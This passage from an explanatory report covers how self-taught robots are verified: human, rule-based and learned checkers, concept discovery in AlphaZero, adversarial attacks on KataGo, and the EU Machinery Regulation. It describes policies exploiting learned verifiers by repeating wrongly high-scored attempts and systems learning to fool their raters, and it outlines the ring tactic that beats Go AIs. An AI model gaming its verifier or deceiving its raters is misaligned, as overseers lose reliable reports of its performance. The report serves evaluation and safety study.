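| A learned model | The behaviour resembles what the model has learned to count as success | The robot, task or type of video is unfamiliar |
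| The policy's own signals | The behaviour is normal or certain by the policy's own standards | The policy fails in a familiar way |

People know best what the task is meant to achieve. They can compare two attempts, score one as it happens, or take over when something goes wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that researchers often report how well an automatic verifier agrees with people, but much less often report how reliable those people were. Human judgement also stops being an independent check if the system learns to fool its raters.

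Rules take little effort to apply and give consistent results. They can also measure by how much the robot passed or failed. If the arm must stay at least 0.3 metres from a guest's face, an attempt whose closest approach was 0.5 metres passes by 0.2 metres, and one that came within 0.25 metres fails by 0.05 metres. Applying this rule requires the position of the face, which a simulator can supply exactly but a real robot has to estimate. Many benchmarks also check only how an attempt ends, so a robot that knocks over a vase while delivering a mug still gets full marks. According to Wan and colleagues, results from benchmarks that check safety separately consistently show that policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

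A learned verifier can score ordinary video without a rule for every task. *Physical AI* describes AutoEval, which uses learned classifiers to score attempts and a learned policy to reset the scene. One robot station ran about 850 drawer-opening attempts a day, with three human interventions in 24 hours. The results closely matched those of human-run tests. At that rate, 30,000 trials would take about five weeks.

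But such a verifier would have trouble confirming a very low failure rate. If it wrongly rejected 5% of successful attempts, it would report 1,500 failures in 30,000 trials that had all succeeded, and people would have to review them all. Missed failures are worse, because nobody knows which trials to review. Wan and colleagues cite a study in which leading AI models that interpret images judged a failed attempt to open a drawer to be a success.

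A verifier can also measure something simpler than success. The verifier in Zhang and Shah's VERITAS, for example, measures only how closely a movement follows the path drawn on the first camera image. The image is flat, so a gripper could follow the path perfectly and still pass in front of the mug. The path would also be out of date if the mug moved during the attempt.

Wan and colleagues conclude that there is "no free checker" because a verifier's verdicts become less trustworthy as they take fewer resources and less effort to obtain. The errors matter most when a robot trains on the verdicts. A verifier that is wrong about one attempt in 1,000 may be good enough to rank two trained robots, but a robot that practises for high scores may find an attempt that is wrongly scored high and repeat it.

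They suggest checking for this with verifiers that the robot never trained on. Suppose practice raises the robot's score from 60 to 90 on the verifier that supplied its reward, but only from 60 to 66 on the others. The others then confirm only a fifth of the improvement. This check would be especially useful for a self-taught robot, because its training optimises a score directly. Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark in robotics that tests how easily policies can exploit learned verifiers.

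### Learning from AlphaZero

All of these methods rely on a robot's behaviour or its warning signals. Researchers can also study the network itself to find out what it has learned. The most encouraging example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity, although it was trained without any human games.

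In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and that a position further along that direction has more of the concept.

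They searched for such directions in four steps:

1. **Find a plan.** They used AlphaZero's tree search to identify a sequence of moves it preferred and alternatives it rejected.
2. **Find what sets it apart.** They calculated a direction that separated the preferred sequence from the alternatives, using as few of the network's numbers as possible.
3. **Check that it can be taught.** They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system that didn't yet know it.
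4. **Check that it is new.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did.

The researchers then tested the concepts on four chess grandmasters and reported their scores in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

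| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. The detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the defence around the opponent's king and later made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen. The grandmaster called the move "clever" after seeing the calculations.

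This shows that people can learn at least something from a self-taught system. The evidence that the grandmasters learned the actual concepts is weaker. Each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, and the fourth grandmaster improved by just one puzzle. The later puzzles may have been easier, and there was no control group. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answer was likely to be an unusual move.

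A more basic problem with using the method as a safety check is that Schut and colleagues deliberately selected concepts that could be taught, so their success doesn't show how much of what AlphaZero learned can't be taught. The method also finds concepts a network has learned, while someone inspecting a kitchen robot may be more concerned about what it has failed to learn.

### What strong Go programs missed

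The Go program KataGo, which learned largely by self-play, had a serious weakness that had not shown in its results against strong players. Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they report that this program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo was set to play at a superhuman level.

The opponent won without playing Go well in the usual sense. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The trick also worked against other top programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

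KataGo's earlier opponents had little reason to play this way, so its record was a good guide to ordinary games but not to games against an opponent looking for a weakness. The 3/n bound fails for the same reason when someone can choose the trials. Most guests won't try to make a robot drop a mug, but a bored child might, and would soon learn how.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this weakness. They trained a program on positions that showed the trick, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and tried a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found another version of the ring.

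These experiments show that an agent can practise against itself for millions of games without discovering a mistake that a person can learn to exploit. Makers of self-taught robots therefore have good reason to pay people, or train other programs, to look for failures before customers find them. The experiments don't show that self-play caused the weakness, because they didn't include an equally strong program that had learned only from people.

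### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, some checks on learning machines are becoming law. The EU adopted the Machinery Regulation in 2023 to replace an older directive, and its corrected text sets 20 January 2027 as the date from which it applies. It includes specific requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy:

- The maker's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is intended to change after sale.
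- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the maker must ensure that the data is kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

Where relevant, the robot must also respond appropriately to people and communicate what it is about to do in a way they can understand. A robot trained in full isolation would probably need extra work to meet these requirements.

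If a self-evolving system performs a safety function itself, such as detecting a hand and stopping the arm, the law requires the maker to involve an independent assessment body rather than certify the system alone. A robot could learn to pour coffee without triggering this requirement if a conventional system handled its emergency stop, which gives makers another reason to keep the runtime monitor simple and separate from the policy.

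The regulation doesn't require anyone to understand the network, and it doesn't distinguish between skills learned from a tutor and skills the robot taught itself. A maker can enforce a limit on movement space with a monitor, but the "defined task" is harder to check. If a robot brings coffee to a guest who asked for water, it has stayed within its movement space, but whether it has stayed within its task depends on how the maker described the task.
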